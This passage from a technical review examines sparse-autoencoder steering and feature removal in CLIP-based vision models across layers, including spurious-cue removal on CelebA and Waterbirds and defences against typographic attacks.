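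The steerability score is the similarity between that word and the feature's label, as measured by a separate text-embedding model. The labels come from CLIP-Dissect, which automatically compares a feature's activations across many images with CLIP's similarity scores for a list of concepts. The best-matching concept becomes the label, and the strength of the match is the feature's interpretability score. A poor label can therefore make a feature look hard to steer even if it has a strong and consistent effect.

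The choice of layer follows from how LLaVA works. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) describes layer 22, counting from zero, as the second-to-last layer and the one whose output a later LLaVA model takes as input. No further block of the image model processes the edit, as with layer 11 in the tests by Joseph and colleagues. Unlike in those tests, the patch tokens matter here, and a whole language model still has to process them. The choice doesn't show that layer 22 is better than earlier layers. *VisualScratchpad* used layer 18 for its case studies because the features there matched objects well.

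Kulkarni and colleagues divided the features by whether they scored above or below average on each measure:

| | Low steerability | High steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Low interpretability | 36.3% | 25.0% |
| High interpretability | 19.9% | 18.8% |

Of the features, 38.7% are above average in interpretability and 43.9% in steerability. If the two properties were unrelated, 17.0% of features would be above average in both, close to the observed 18.8%. Interpretability therefore barely predicts whether a feature will steer LLaVA.

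The 18.8% also depends on the threshold for counting a feature as steerable. Ordinary neurons at layer 22 had an average steerability of 0.173, compared with 0.232 for the SAE features in this analysis. With the neuron average as the threshold, the share of features that are both interpretable and steerable rises to 29.1%, and almost three quarters of all features count as steerable.

To improve the dictionary, Kulkarni and colleagues kept the 30,000 features with the highest combined scores and added about 2,200 new ones, each assigned a named concept that the retained features didn't cover. They trained the new features to help recover the reconstruction quality lost by pruning, to match CLIP's own scores for their concepts across images, and to make those concepts detectable in the reconstructed activations. The result is a concept bottleneck SAE, named after models that make predictions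 through a fixed list of concepts.

| Features in the LLaVA test | Interpretability | Steerability (white image) |
|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.154 | 0.203 |
| Discarded features | 0.084 | 0.162 |
| Retained features | 0.238 | 0.252 |
| New concept features | 0.323 | 0.219 |
| Complete new dictionary | 0.244 | 0.250 |

Average steerability rises by 23%, from 0.203 to 0.250, but mainly because the worst features no longer count towards the average. The retained features keep their old weights and score slightly higher on their own than the full new dictionary does. The new features add concepts a user can ask for by name, which may be more useful than the higher average.

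For image generation, Kulkarni and colleagues used UnCLIP, which produces a new picture from the CLIP representation of an existing one. They used DINOv2 embeddings to compare each generated picture with the 16 images that most strongly activated the feature. In the white-image test, the average similarity rose only from 0.654 to 0.664. These values are much higher than LLaVA's because they come from a different embedding space, so they don't mean that UnCLIP is easier to steer. Features from the original SAE often produced noisy pictures, while the new concept features gave cleaner ones.

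A concept may be easy to steer in LLaVA and hard to steer in UnCLIP, or the reverse. Across 1,329 concepts with a feature in both new dictionaries, the correlation between the LLaVA and UnCLIP steerability scores was only 0.06. The two systems use different CLIP models, layers and numbers of tokens, so it's unclear which difference is responsible. Still, it's risky to assume that the best layer for one kind of output is also the best for another.

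The relationship between steering strength and effect may also differ between setups. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) trained CLIP itself to produce sparse features and connected it to a language model. The generated text moved towards the target label roughly in proportion to both the steering strength and the number of features changed. In Joseph and colleagues' test, however, the effect levels off by a strength of 150.

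### Label-free visual steering

Chatzoudis and colleagues wanted to improve CLIP's accuracy without using labels. Their method, VS2, encodes the CLS token $x$ with a TopK SAE, multiplies all its active features by a factor $\gamma$ (unrelated to the earlier threshold), and adds the resulting change to the original token with a weight $\lambda$. It then restores the token's original length. Before that last step, the edited token is

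$$x + \alpha\,(x - b) + \alpha\, r, \qquad \alpha = \lambda(\gamma - 1)$$

where $b$ is the SAE's bias, which is close to the average token, and $r$ is the SAE's reconstruction minus $x$. On CIFAR-100, the best settings for the smaller model were $\gamma = 1.5$ and $\lambda = 2.1$, so $\alpha$ is 1.05. The method roughly doubles the difference between an image and the average image.

With a perfect SAE, $r$ would be zero and the individual features would drop out of the formula. Subtracting the average token and adding the difference back would then have the same effect without an SAE. The main comparison doesn't include this edit, so it's hard to tell how much the sparse features contribute. VS2 also can't change one property while leaving others alone, because it amplifies everything that distinguishes an image from the average.

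With 16-pixel patches, steering raised CLIP's classification accuracy from 64.0% to 68.1% on CIFAR-100, from 55.1% to 56.1% on a dataset of bird species, and from 61.1% to 62.9% on a small version of ImageNet. The gains depend on how well the SAE fits the images. When Chatzoudis and colleagues trained one SAE on all three datasets and applied it to photographs of aircraft, accuracy fell from 24.9% to 18.6%. Steering only the images that the SAE reconstructed well prevented this loss, but a strict limit on reconstruction error excluded every aircraft image.

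They also ran a small test of depth on CIFAR-100, numbering the layers from one:

| Layers steered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63.96% |
| 12 | 68.08% |
| 11 and 12 | 65.72% |
| 10, 11 and 12 | 59.36% |

Chatzoudis and colleagues conclude that steering works best at the final layer. In their test, adding edits at layers 10 and 11 made the result worse, but they never steered either layer alone. The extra edits may push the token too far. If each edit doubled the token's distance from the average and nothing in between counteracted it, three edits would multiply that distance by eight. A fairer comparison would steer one layer at a time and tune the strength for each.

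Choosing which features to amplify could bring much larger gains. In a second experiment, Chatzoudis and colleagues found similar training images for each test image and used those training images' true labels to choose the features. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 reached 85.4%. Most of that gain comes from the labelled training images, since the same procedure applied to ordinary CLIP embeddings reached 84.1%.

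Directions for similar classes can also overlap heavily. For each CIFAR-100 class, the researchers built a steering direction from the ten images that CLIP classified most confidently. The cosine similarity between two classes' directions averaged 0.23, but it was 0.91 for beetles and cockroaches and 0.84 for dolphins and sharks. These measurements are from "layer 11", which could be the last or second-last block because the paper numbers layers inconsistently. Even this close to the output, steering strongly towards one class can raise the score of the most similar class almost as much.

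## Removing unwanted features layer by layer: CelebA and Waterbirds

Amplifying a feature until it dominates CLIP's answer can't show whether a layer separates that feature from others, so Joseph and colleagues also tried removing features. At each of CLIP's 12 layers, they removed the SAE features for a misleading property and checked whether classification improved. They concluded that the middle layers disentangle features best. Their results for hair colour fit this fairly well, though the margins are small, while the results for backgrounds depend heavily on which SAE they used.

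### Two tasks with misleading cues

CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits with labels for attributes such as hair colour. Joseph and colleagues had CLIP classify each face as male or female and treated blond hair as the misleading cue. Most studies, such as *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026), instead predict hair colour and treat gender as the misleading cue, so most published CelebA scores aren't comparable with those of Joseph and colleagues.

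Waterbirds is an artificial dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is the unwanted cue. Joseph and colleagues didn't train CLIP on either task, but it could easily have learned similar associations from images and captions on the internet.

Each dataset has four groups, whose sizes *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists:

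| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, not blond | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Men, not blond | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |

Before any removal, CLIP's worst-group accuracy was 77.78% on CelebA and 22.43% on Waterbirds, where guessing would score 50%.

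Joseph and colleagues don't name the worst groups, but on CelebA it is most likely blond men, since a model that associates blond hair with women would misclassify them. The paper probably used a balanced CelebA subset of 720 images, 180 from each group, because CLIP's worst-group accuracy of 77.78% is 140 out of 180 and every overall accuracy in the paper corresponds to a whole number of images out of 720. CLIP would then have made 52 errors, 40 of them in the worst group.

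The worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds all correspond to whole numbers of images out of 642; for example, 22.43% is 144 images. Only the two waterbird groups contain 642 images, so the worst group is presumably waterbirds on land.

### Selecting the features

To find the features for a cue, Joseph and colleagues split the training images into those with the cue, $D_A$, and those without it, $D_{\bar A}$. At each layer $l$, they selected the features whose average strength was higher on $D_A$ by more than a threshold $\tau$:

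$$F^l = \big\{\, j : \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_A}[f^l_j(x)] > \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\bar A}}[f^l_j(x)] + \tau \,\big\}$$

They set these features to zero and ran the remaining blocks. For each layer, they tried thresholds from 0.000001 to 1 on the validation images and kept two. The strict threshold maximizes both overall and worst-group accuracy. The relaxed threshold prioritizes worst-group accuracy, even if accuracy on the other groups drops by up to 4%. They then measured accuracy on separate test images.

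Setting an SAE feature to zero has no effect on images where it is inactive, which limits side effects. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) show how much selective removal can help. They trained a convolutional network on images of the digestive tract, some with an artificial timestamp, and then removed the direction for the timestamp. Accuracy on images without timestamps was 83% when they removed the direction from every image, but 97% when they removed it only where the model appeared to detect a timestamp.

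A weakness of the selection rule is that it also selects features for anything that tends to occur with the cue. In CelebA's training set, 94% of the blond people are women, compared with 52% of the others. A feature that fires at strength 1 for every woman and 0 for every man would average 0.94 on the blond images and 0.52 on the rest, so the rule would select it at any threshold below about 0.42. Removing it would make CLIP less likely to predict "female", which could correct errors on blond men without changing how the model represents hair.

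Both thresholds limit this problem, because removing a feature for women should also cause errors on women. The images that most strongly activate the selected features do show blond hair. But Joseph and colleagues show only a few examples and don't report how many features they removed at each layer. Comparing blond women with other women, and blond men with other men, would be a cleaner way to select the features.

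On Waterbirds, the direction of the comparison is also unclear. The paper defines the cue $A$ as a water background, so the rule should find features for water. But if the worst group is waterbirds on land, the land features mislead the model. The paper's example images show features for both land and water, so the paper may apply the rule in both directions.

### CelebA: a broad peak around layers 7 to 9

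Joseph and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment with five SAEs, three trained on ImageNet (one penalty-trained and two TopK) and two TopK SAEs trained on CelebA. Their main table gives the best SAE's result at each layer. The table below adds the gain averaged over all the SAEs tested at that layer, calculated from the full results in the paper's appendix and converted into images out of 180.

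| Layer | Strict, best SAE | Strict, average gain | Relaxed, best SAE | Relaxed, average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.44% | 1.0 | 81.67% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 78.89% | 0.4 | 80.56% | 3.4 |
| 2 | 79.44% | 1.0 | 82.78% | 6.5 |
| 3 | 78.89% | 0.6 | 83.33% | 6.2 |
| 4 | 80.00% | 1.0 | 80.56% | 3.2 |
| 5 | 78.89% | 1.6 | 80.56% | 3.0 |
| 6 | 80.00% | 3.2 | 81.11% | 3.8 |
| 7 | 81.11% | 5.4 | 84.44% | 9.6 |
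| 8 | 81.11% | 4.2 | 85.56% | 10.6 |
| 9 | 79.44% | 1.8 | 86.67% | 10.0 |
| 10 | 80.00% | 1.8 | 83.89% | 4.0 |
| 11 | 80.56% | 2.0 | 83.33% | 3.2 |

With the strict threshold, worst-group accuracy rises from 77.78% to 81.11% at layers 7 and 8, which is six more images classified correctly. Layer 11 is within one image of this result, and the worst layers are within four. If two equally good layers disagreed on only four images, all four would favour the same layer one time in eight. The best-SAE results therefore don't reliably distinguish layer 7 from any other layer.

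The evidence for a gain over the original model is only slightly stronger. If the removal corrected six errors and caused none, a result at least that lopsided would happen by chance about one time in 32. If it corrected eight and caused two, the chance would be about one in nine. Joseph and colleagues don't report which images changed, repeated runs, or confidence intervals.

The averages are better evidence for the middle of the model. At layer 7, all five SAEs gain five or six images. Layer 11's high score comes from the penalty-trained SAE, while the other four gain between zero and two. Choosing the best SAE by its test result hides this difference. But agreement between SAEs doesn't remove the uncertainty from having so few images, because all five are tested on the same 180 people and may be correcting the same few borderline cases.

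The relaxed threshold gives larger effects. The best SAE, at layer 9, reaches 86.67%, a gain of 16 images, but the worst at that layer reaches only 79.44%. On average, layers 7, 8 and 9 perform almost equally well and clearly better than the rest. These are the streams after 8, 9 and 10 blocks, so the peak lies on the border between middle and late layers. Layers 2 and 3 form a smaller peak, with gains of about six images.

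The best relaxed result also barely hurts the other groups. The number of correctly classified images rises by 14 overall and by 16 in the worst group, so if the same group is still the worst, the other three together lose two. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) recommends a similar check, reporting the average of the group accuracies alongside the worst one. In a balanced sample, that average equals overall accuracy, but a gain in one group can still mask a loss in another.

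At layer 9, the relaxed threshold for the penalty-trained SAE beats the strict one on both overall and worst-group accuracy, although the strict one was supposed to maximize both. The thresholds must have ranked differently on the validation images than on the test images. If the thresholds were chosen on the full validation set, it included only 182 images of blond men, so some of the differences between layers probably come from how well a threshold happened to transfer to the test images.

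The quality of the dictionaries doesn't obviously explain the peak. The ImageNet-trained TopK SAEs with 64 active features fit layers 9 and 10 slightly better than layers 7 and 8, but their strict gains are only one and two images at layers 9 and 10, compared with five and six at layers 7 and 8. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared SAEs from Joseph and colleagues at layers 3, 5, 7 and 9 with SAEs that had random weights. Among features that rarely activate, it found some with clearer meanings at layers 3 and 9, while many at layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. The inspection was informal, but it gives no sign that the features at layer 7 are unusually clean.

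### Waterbirds: a different best layer for each SAE

For Waterbirds, Joseph and colleagues tested one penalty-trained SAE and two TopK SAEs, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Waterbirds. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Layer | Strict, best SAE | Relaxed, penalty-trained | Relaxed, TopK (ImageNet) | Relaxed, TopK (Waterbirds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.43% | 22.43% | 20.25% | 22.43% |
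| 1 | 22.43% | 22.43% | 30.84% | 19.16% |
| 2 | 24.61% | 24.61% | 21.65% | 23.68% |
| 3 | 24.14% | 33.96% | 22.43% | 19.31% |
| 4 | 23.21% | 27.73% | 27.26% | 22.43% |
| 5 | 22.74% | 36.60% | 25.55% | 22.43% |
| 6 | 22.43% | 33.18% | 24.14% | 30.22% |
| 7 | 22.43% | 28.66% | 22.43% | 22.43% |
| 8 | 22.43% | 24.92% | 22.43% | 22.43% |
| 9 | 22.74% | 22.74% | 22.43% | 22.43% |
| 10 | 22.43% | 22.27% | 22.43% | 22.43% |
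| 11 | 22.43% | 23.83% | 22.59% | 21.18% |

Worst-group accuracy peaked at layer 2, with a gain of 14 images out of 642, only three more than at layer 3. The paper's main table makes layer 2 look better than it was, because it pairs the best overall accuracy (71.95%) with the best worst-group accuracy (24.61%), which came from different SAEs. The penalty-trained SAE reached 24.61% in the worst group, but its overall accuracy was 68.99%, barely above the original 68.81%. The ImageNet TopK SAE raised overall accuracy to 71.95% but lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.65%. The row for layer 0 also mixes two SAEs, which hides a fall in worst-group accuracy from 22.43% to 20.25%.

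At layers 6, 7, 8, 10 and 11, the strict results for all three SAEs match the original model's, with overall accuracy identical to two decimal places. Most likely, the search found no helpful threshold on the validation images and removed no features, or none that affected accuracy. These results therefore don't show that background features are missing or entangled at those layers. With the relaxed threshold, the penalty-trained SAE classifies 69 more images correctly at layer 6 and 40 more at layer 7.

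The relaxed gains are too large to be noise from a few images. At layer 5, the penalty-trained SAE raises accuracy to 36.6%, a gain of 91 images. If Joseph and colleagues used the whole test set of 5,794 images, the other groups lost only about 18 in total. The best layer is much less certain, because the three SAEs peak at layers 5, 1 and 6. Layer 6 has the highest average, slightly ahead of layer 5, and is the only layer where all three SAEs improve on the original model.

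An accuracy of 36.6% is still well below the 50% expected by chance. CLIP continues to misclassify almost two thirds of the group, either because much of the background's influence remains or because something else makes it less likely to answer "waterbird". For example, captions for photographs of ducks rarely use that word.

### Random features and single neurons

As a control, Joseph and colleagues removed random SAE features. On CelebA, this changed the number of correctly classified images in the worst group by between −1 and +2 across all layers, SAEs and thresholds. On Waterbirds, the range was −2 to +1. The larger gains from targeted removal therefore depend on which features the rule selected. The comparison slightly favours targeted removal because it benefited from the threshold search, but testing on separate images should have limited that advantage.

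Removing random features mostly leaves accuracy exactly the same, even at layers where the SAE misses about 30% of the variance. This suggests that Joseph and colleagues kept the SAE's error term, so the gains don't simply come from replacing the activations with an imperfect copy. In one case, for the ImageNet TopK SAE at layer 2 on Waterbirds, removing random features reduced overall accuracy considerably, from 68.81% to 64.20%.

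On CelebA, applying the selection rule to CLIP's 768 individual neurons gained at most two images with the strict threshold, at layer 0. With the relaxed threshold, the neurons reached 80.56% at layer 1, matching the best SAE at that layer. The SAEs' advantage was clearest in the part of the model where removal works best. At layer 9, the best SAE gained 16 images, while the neurons gained none.

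On Waterbirds, removing neurons didn't change either accuracy at any layer, which again suggests that the search usually chose to remove nothing. Zeroing is also more disruptive for a neuron than for an SAE feature. An SAE feature is already zero whenever it's inactive, but a neuron in the residual stream may normally be far from zero, so zeroing it can disrupt the model's representation of every image. Setting each neuron to its average value would make the comparison fairer.

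### Replacing a misleading cue at successive depths

In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) approached the same problem without SAEs, using models trained on the task. They tested how far into a network they could still undo a cue's effect by editing the tokens at the cue's position. They fine-tuned a convolutional network and a base-size vision transformer with 16-pixel patches on Waterbirds and UrbanCars. In UrbanCars, both the background and an accompanying object are misleading cues.

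They used activation patching. They removed the cue from a copy of each image, then replaced the original image's activations with those from the copy, one layer at a time and only for the tokens at the cue's position. A score of 1 means that patching changes the predicted class's logit as much as removing the cue from the image does, and a score of 0 means that the logit doesn't change.

Before the first block, the replacement is almost the same as editing the picture, so the score has to be close to 1. The experiment can therefore show how deep into the model this kind of edit keeps working, but not which layer separates two properties best. In the vision transformer, the score dropped to a low value and stayed there in 93.1% of Waterbirds cases and 89.4% of UrbanCars cases. The drop came at a median depth of 57% for Waterbirds and 62% for UrbanCars, which is roughly seven blocks into the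 model for both. The depth varied between images, and the middle half of the Waterbirds cases lay between 50% and 65%.

This is close to the depth where removing SAE features stops helping on Waterbirds. The penalty-trained SAE's relaxed gains shrink from layer 6 on and almost disappear by layer 9. But the two declines may have different causes. Wang and Lu left the CLS token and the bird's patches unchanged, so their edit fails once the background's influence has moved into those tokens, even if that influence is still easy to separate from the bird. Joseph and colleagues could also remove features from the CLS token.

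Wang and Lu also trained a small network to fill in the tokens at the cue's position, so that a correction no longer required a second version of the image. They compared several ways of choosing the layer, with results averaged over both datasets and both types of network:

| Where the correction takes place | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| No correction | about 62% |
| Random layer | 79.7% |
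| Best single layer for all images | 82.7% |
| Layer predicted for each image | 85.6% |
| Target layer computed from both versions of the image | 87.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from making any correction, even at a random layer. Choosing the best fixed layer instead of a random one adds 3 points, and choosing a layer for each image adds about 3 more. These averages include the convolutional network, so they don't show how large the effect is for vision transformers alone. Still, they suggest that a sweep that uses the same edit depth for every image, like that of Joseph and colleagues, may miss part of what editing can achieve.

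### Diffuse and localised features

To explain why the two tasks peak at different layers, Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse features, such as land and water backgrounds, may separate best in earlier layers, before they become entangled with other features. More localised features, such as blond hair, may separate better in later ones.

Their results fit the predicted order under both thresholds, with backgrounds peaking at layer 2 or 5 and hair at layers 7 and 8 or layer 9. Averaging the results for the relaxed threshold over the SAEs narrows the gap but keeps the order, with backgrounds best at layers 5 and 6 and hair at layers 7 to 9. The results from Wang and Lu are also compatible with the idea, since the drop comes slightly later in UrbanCars, where some cues are objects. But that difference is small compared with the variation between images, and the main results don't separate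 objects from backgrounds.

However, two attributes can't establish the hypothesis. Even if the spread of a feature had no influence on its best layer, one of the two would probably peak earlier, and half the time it would be the background. Hair and backgrounds also differ in much more than spread, since they come from different datasets with different classes, and Joseph and colleagues tested them with different sets of SAEs. Hair may not even be localised, because CLIP with 32-pixel patches divides an image into only 49 squares, and hair may cover many of them in a close portrait. The paper's third task, a defence against misleading written text, adds no evidence because the researchers ran it only at the last layer.

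Other findings don't fit the hypothesis well. Lepori and colleagues' shape and colour swaps worked only in CLIP's early layers, even though the features were highly localised, with each object covering only one or a few patches. That model had learned to compare the objects, so the best layer may depend on both how much space a property covers and when the model uses it.

Backgrounds can also be separable at the end of the model. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) split CLIP's final image embedding into learned concept directions and set those for backgrounds to zero, which raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6%. In the sweep by Joseph and colleagues, removing features at layer 11 raised accuracy by at most 1.4 points, or nine images. Part of the difference may come from how the concepts were chosen. The embedding study looked for concepts whose best-matching descriptions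 shared a background but named different birds, so it was less likely to remove information about the birds. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) scores each attention head in the last four layers of three CLIP models for background bias, but does not test earlier layers.

Pahde and colleagues studied a wider range of cues, including small objects such as pacemakers and image-wide changes in brightness. In their convolutional networks, the best layer depended on the cue. They could detect pacemakers in chest X-rays from layers near the output but not from early ones, which agrees with the hypothesis. Middle layers worked better for locating a timestamp in the image, and earlier layers worked better for locating the black circle that a microscope leaves around a picture. The best layer for locating a cue could also differ from the best one for detecting it. They also removed cues from vision transformers,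 but they compared layers only for detecting and locating cues in convolutional networks.

A direct test would vary how much of the image a cue covers while keeping its content the same. For example, a researcher could tint one patch, a quarter of the image or the whole image blue, pair each tint with the same class equally often during training, and remove the tint features at every layer. Repeating the test with small and large patterns could show whether the type of cue matters more than its size. For natural features, the insertion test of Han and colleagues could measure spread, since it counts the patches needed to restore a feature's activation.

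Such a test would need several SAEs per layer, with the SAE and threshold chosen on validation images, and many more than 180 test images in the worst group. Researchers would also need to record which images change at each layer, so that they could compare layers image by image. If the hypothesis is right, the best layer should move earlier as the tint spreads. If the best layer is the same for every size of tint but differs between tints and patterns, the type of feature would be a better explanation than its spread.

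## Where written text in an image takes effect

Written text is a convenient feature for comparing methods because researchers can add it to any photograph and know where it is and what it says. In a typographic attack, someone writes "tiger" across a picture of another object, and CLIP often classifies the picture as a tiger. Each attacked image has one label for the object and another for the written word, so researchers can measure whether an edit to the model reduces the text's influence and whether the model can still recognize the object.

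The attack's success depends heavily on the word. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 words on a CLIP model with 32-pixel patches. Writing "orange" around the border made the model choose that class for 83% of images, compared with 2.5% for "wing". Average success rates therefore depend on the choice of words.

### When text reaches the CLS token

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, used linear probes to find the depth at which written text enters the CLS token. They took images from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and wrote the name of a wrong class at a random place on each. At every layer, they trained one probe to predict the object and another to predict the written word. They repeated this for five OpenCLIP models (open versions of CLIP), from a base-size model with 12 blocks to one with 48.

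Object information builds up gradually over the layers. In all five models, however, probe accuracy for text is low in the early layers, rises abruptly in the second half, and exceeds 99% at the end.

The probes cover only the CLS token, so they show when information about the text reaches that token, not when the model first represents it. The patch tokens covering the letters must hold some information about them from the start. The lack of image content in the early CLS token doesn't fully explain the late rise, because object information is already accumulating there.

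Hufe and colleagues also applied the probes between the two steps of each block. Attention steps raised the accuracy of both probes, while feed-forward steps tended to lower it. The rise is expected, since only attention can bring information from the patches to the CLS token. To explain the fall, they counted the principal components (directions ordered by how much the data vary along them) needed to cover 95% of the CLS token's variance. In the base model, this number also tended to rise after attention steps and fall after feed-forward steps, most clearly at layers 3 to 7, though layers 9 and 11 broke the pattern.

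They suggest that the feed-forward networks compress or discard information, but the count would also fall if a feed-forward network made a few directions much larger and left the rest intact. The text probe is almost perfect by the last layer, so any text information that the feed-forward networks obscure in earlier layers is not permanently lost.

### Switching off attention heads

Because attention brings the text in, Hufe and colleagues looked for the responsible heads. They scored each head by the share of the CLS token's attention to patches that falls on text. If $A_t(x)$ is the attention from the CLS token to patch $t$ of image $x$, the score is

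$$T = \sum_{x} \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} A_t(x)}{\sum_{t} A_t(x)}$$

The measurement used 10,000 photographs that contained little text of their own, with words added within the lowest two rows of patches. In a 14 by 14 grid, a head that spread its attention evenly would give those two rows 14% of its attention.

In the base model, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all in the second half of the model. The text probe improved rapidly only after these heads. The highest-scoring head is in layer 6, which must be the seventh block, counting from zero, because the sixth block is in the first half.

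A head that always attends mostly to the bottom of the picture would also score highly, whether or not there is text. The next step limits this problem by testing how each head affects CLIP's accuracy. The search switches heads off one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and keeps a head off only if accuracy on attacked images improves. It stops when accuracy on ordinary images has fallen by one percentage point, or when ten heads in a row have brought no improvement.

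Switching a head off means setting its contribution to the CLS token to zero while leaving its contributions to the patch tokens unchanged. The table shows the classification accuracy of each model on ImageNet-100, and of a simple alternative in which a text detector finds and blurs the words before CLIP receives the image.

| Model | Heads switched off | Attacked images, no defence | Attacked, heads off | Attacked, text blurred | Ordinary images, no defence | Ordinary, heads off |
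|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 8 | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| L | 29 | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% | 79.8% | 79.5% |
| H | 24 | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| G | 29 | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% | 83.2% | 82.6% |
| bigG | 26 | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% | 85.1% | 84.7% |

Eight of the base model's 144 heads (5.6%) account for most of the damage. The highest share the paper reports is 10.1%, for model L, but it counts 12 heads per layer in every model. The larger models have 16 per layer, so their true shares are smaller.

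Switching the heads off recovers 60% to 73% of the accuracy lost to the attack. Blurring recovers 79% to 90%, even though it hides the same parts of the object as the text. Covered pixels therefore can't explain all of the loss that remains with the heads off, and the text must still affect the output by other routes.

Switching off the same heads also raised accuracy by 9 to 31 points on three benchmarks of objects with misleading real writing, mostly on paper notes. In a CLIP model for classifying skin lesions, added text lowered accuracy on one dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off heads chosen for that model raised it to 81.4%. Accuracy on ordinary images usually fell by less than one point, with the largest loss, 1.7 points, on aircraft photographs in model L.

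This is good evidence that the defence affects text more than objects, but it also weakens the model's ability to recognize words when that is the task. In a test where CLIP matched pictures of words to a short list, the base model's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0%. Model H's accuracy fell less, from 63.5% to 51.3%, which again suggests that other heads also carry text, especially in larger models.

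Hufe and colleagues also changed the attention of the selected heads gradually. They set the CLS token's attention to itself to a value $\alpha$ and scaled its attention to the patches so that the total stayed at 1. Raising $\alpha$ weakened the attack, and lowering $\alpha$ strengthened it. This is stronger evidence than the attention score alone that the heads play a causal role.

The top-scoring head in the base model seems to make a similar adjustment by itself, since it gives the patches more attention when an image contains text. A separate group of ordinary photographs also had high values for this attention, and many of them had watermarks or copyright tags. A linear probe separated the attacked images from the originals perfectly, but it classified many originals with real writing as free of text. The probe had apparently learned what artificially added words look like, so the head's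 attention was the better detector of text in general, even though it separated the attacked images from the originals less accurately.

### Removing text features after the last block

Joseph and colleagues removed text later, after it had entered the CLS token. They compared SAE features on ImageNet-100 images with and without added words, and selected features by the same mean-difference rule as for hair and backgrounds, but only in the last layer's residual stream. They then added to this set every feature whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with that of a selected feature. Two random directions in 768 dimensions would almost never be that similar, but a similarity of 0.2 is still an angle of 78°, so some of the added features may be only loosely related to text.

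The final set contained 495 of the 49,152 features, and setting them to zero lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. The table compares this with Defense-Prefix, which trains an extra token to put before the class name in CLIP's text input.

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| SAE features removed | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
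| Both | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

Joseph and colleagues describe their SAE defence as state of the art, but Defense-Prefix alone does better on two of the three benchmarks. The SAE leads only on PAINT, by about one image out of 110. Its gain over no defence is much clearer on Disentangling, at roughly 45 of 180 images.

Defense-Prefix leaves the vision transformer unchanged, so it can only work if the final image embedding still contains enough information about the object, despite the text, for different class embeddings to identify it. The SAE result supports the same conclusion, since no later block processes the edited CLS token. Text and object are therefore still partly separable at the end of the model, long after the text information has arrived.

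Joseph and colleagues chose the last layer for simplicity and tried no other, so their result doesn't show that it is the best place to remove text. Their gains also can't be ranked against those of Dyslexify, because the two studies used different CLIP models with different accuracies before the defence. On RTA-100, for example, the undefended base model classified 66% of the images correctly in one study and about 56% in the other.

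### Finding text heads without class labels

In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined the output of each head, because attention on a patch doesn't establish what information a head takes from it. They trained a sparse transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts what the whole attention step adds to the residual stream. Each head has its own encoder, so every feature belongs to one head.

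They scored the features in two ways and averaged the scores over each head. The clarity score is like an unweighted monosemanticity score, computed with CLIP's embeddings of the images that activate a feature most. Object features score high because their images resemble each other, while text features score low because they fire on product labels, book covers and watermarks that have nothing in common except text. As with curve detectors, a low score therefore doesn't mean that a feature lacks a consistent meaning.

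The text attribution score measures which patches would strengthen a feature if the head attended to them more. Let $a$ be the CLS token's attention weights in one head, and let $g_t$ be the amount that token $t$ contributes to the feature per unit of attention. The feature's activation is $b = \sum_t a_t g_t$. Its gradient with respect to the attention score of token $t$, before the softmax, is

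$$a_t\,(g_t - b)$$

This value is positive for tokens that support the feature more than the weighted average does. Liu and colleagues keep only the positive values, then divide the average over text patches by the sum of the averages over text and non-text patches. A ratio of 0.5 means no preference for text. In the base model, one text feature in layer 10 had an attribution score of 0.92 and a clarity of 0.23, while an object feature in the same layer had 0.07 and 0.70.

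The scores disagree about which heads carry text in the earliest blocks but agree from about the middle of the network onward, which fits the depth at which Hufe and colleagues found their text heads. For the defence, however, Liu and colleagues considered only the last fifth of each model, which is the last two blocks in the base model. In the selected heads, they moved all of the CLS token's attention from the patches to the CLS token itself.

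To test whether the effect depends on the specific heads or only on their layers, they also drew 20 random sets of heads for each model from the same late layers, each as large as the set selected by clarity, and applied the same edit. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on images to which an image-editing model had added signs, watermarks and other text.

| Heads suppressed | B | L | H | G | bigG |
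|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low clarity | +18.6 | +14.6 | +23.3 | +18.5 | +12.8 |
| Random, average of 20 sets | −5.1 | −0.8 | +7.9 | +4.8 | −3.7 |
| Random, best of 20 sets | +11.8 | +11.7 | +16.5 | +16.4 | +12.6 |
| Dyslexify, rerun by Liu and colleagues | +18.9 | +16.8 | +13.7 | +10.8 | +8.2 |

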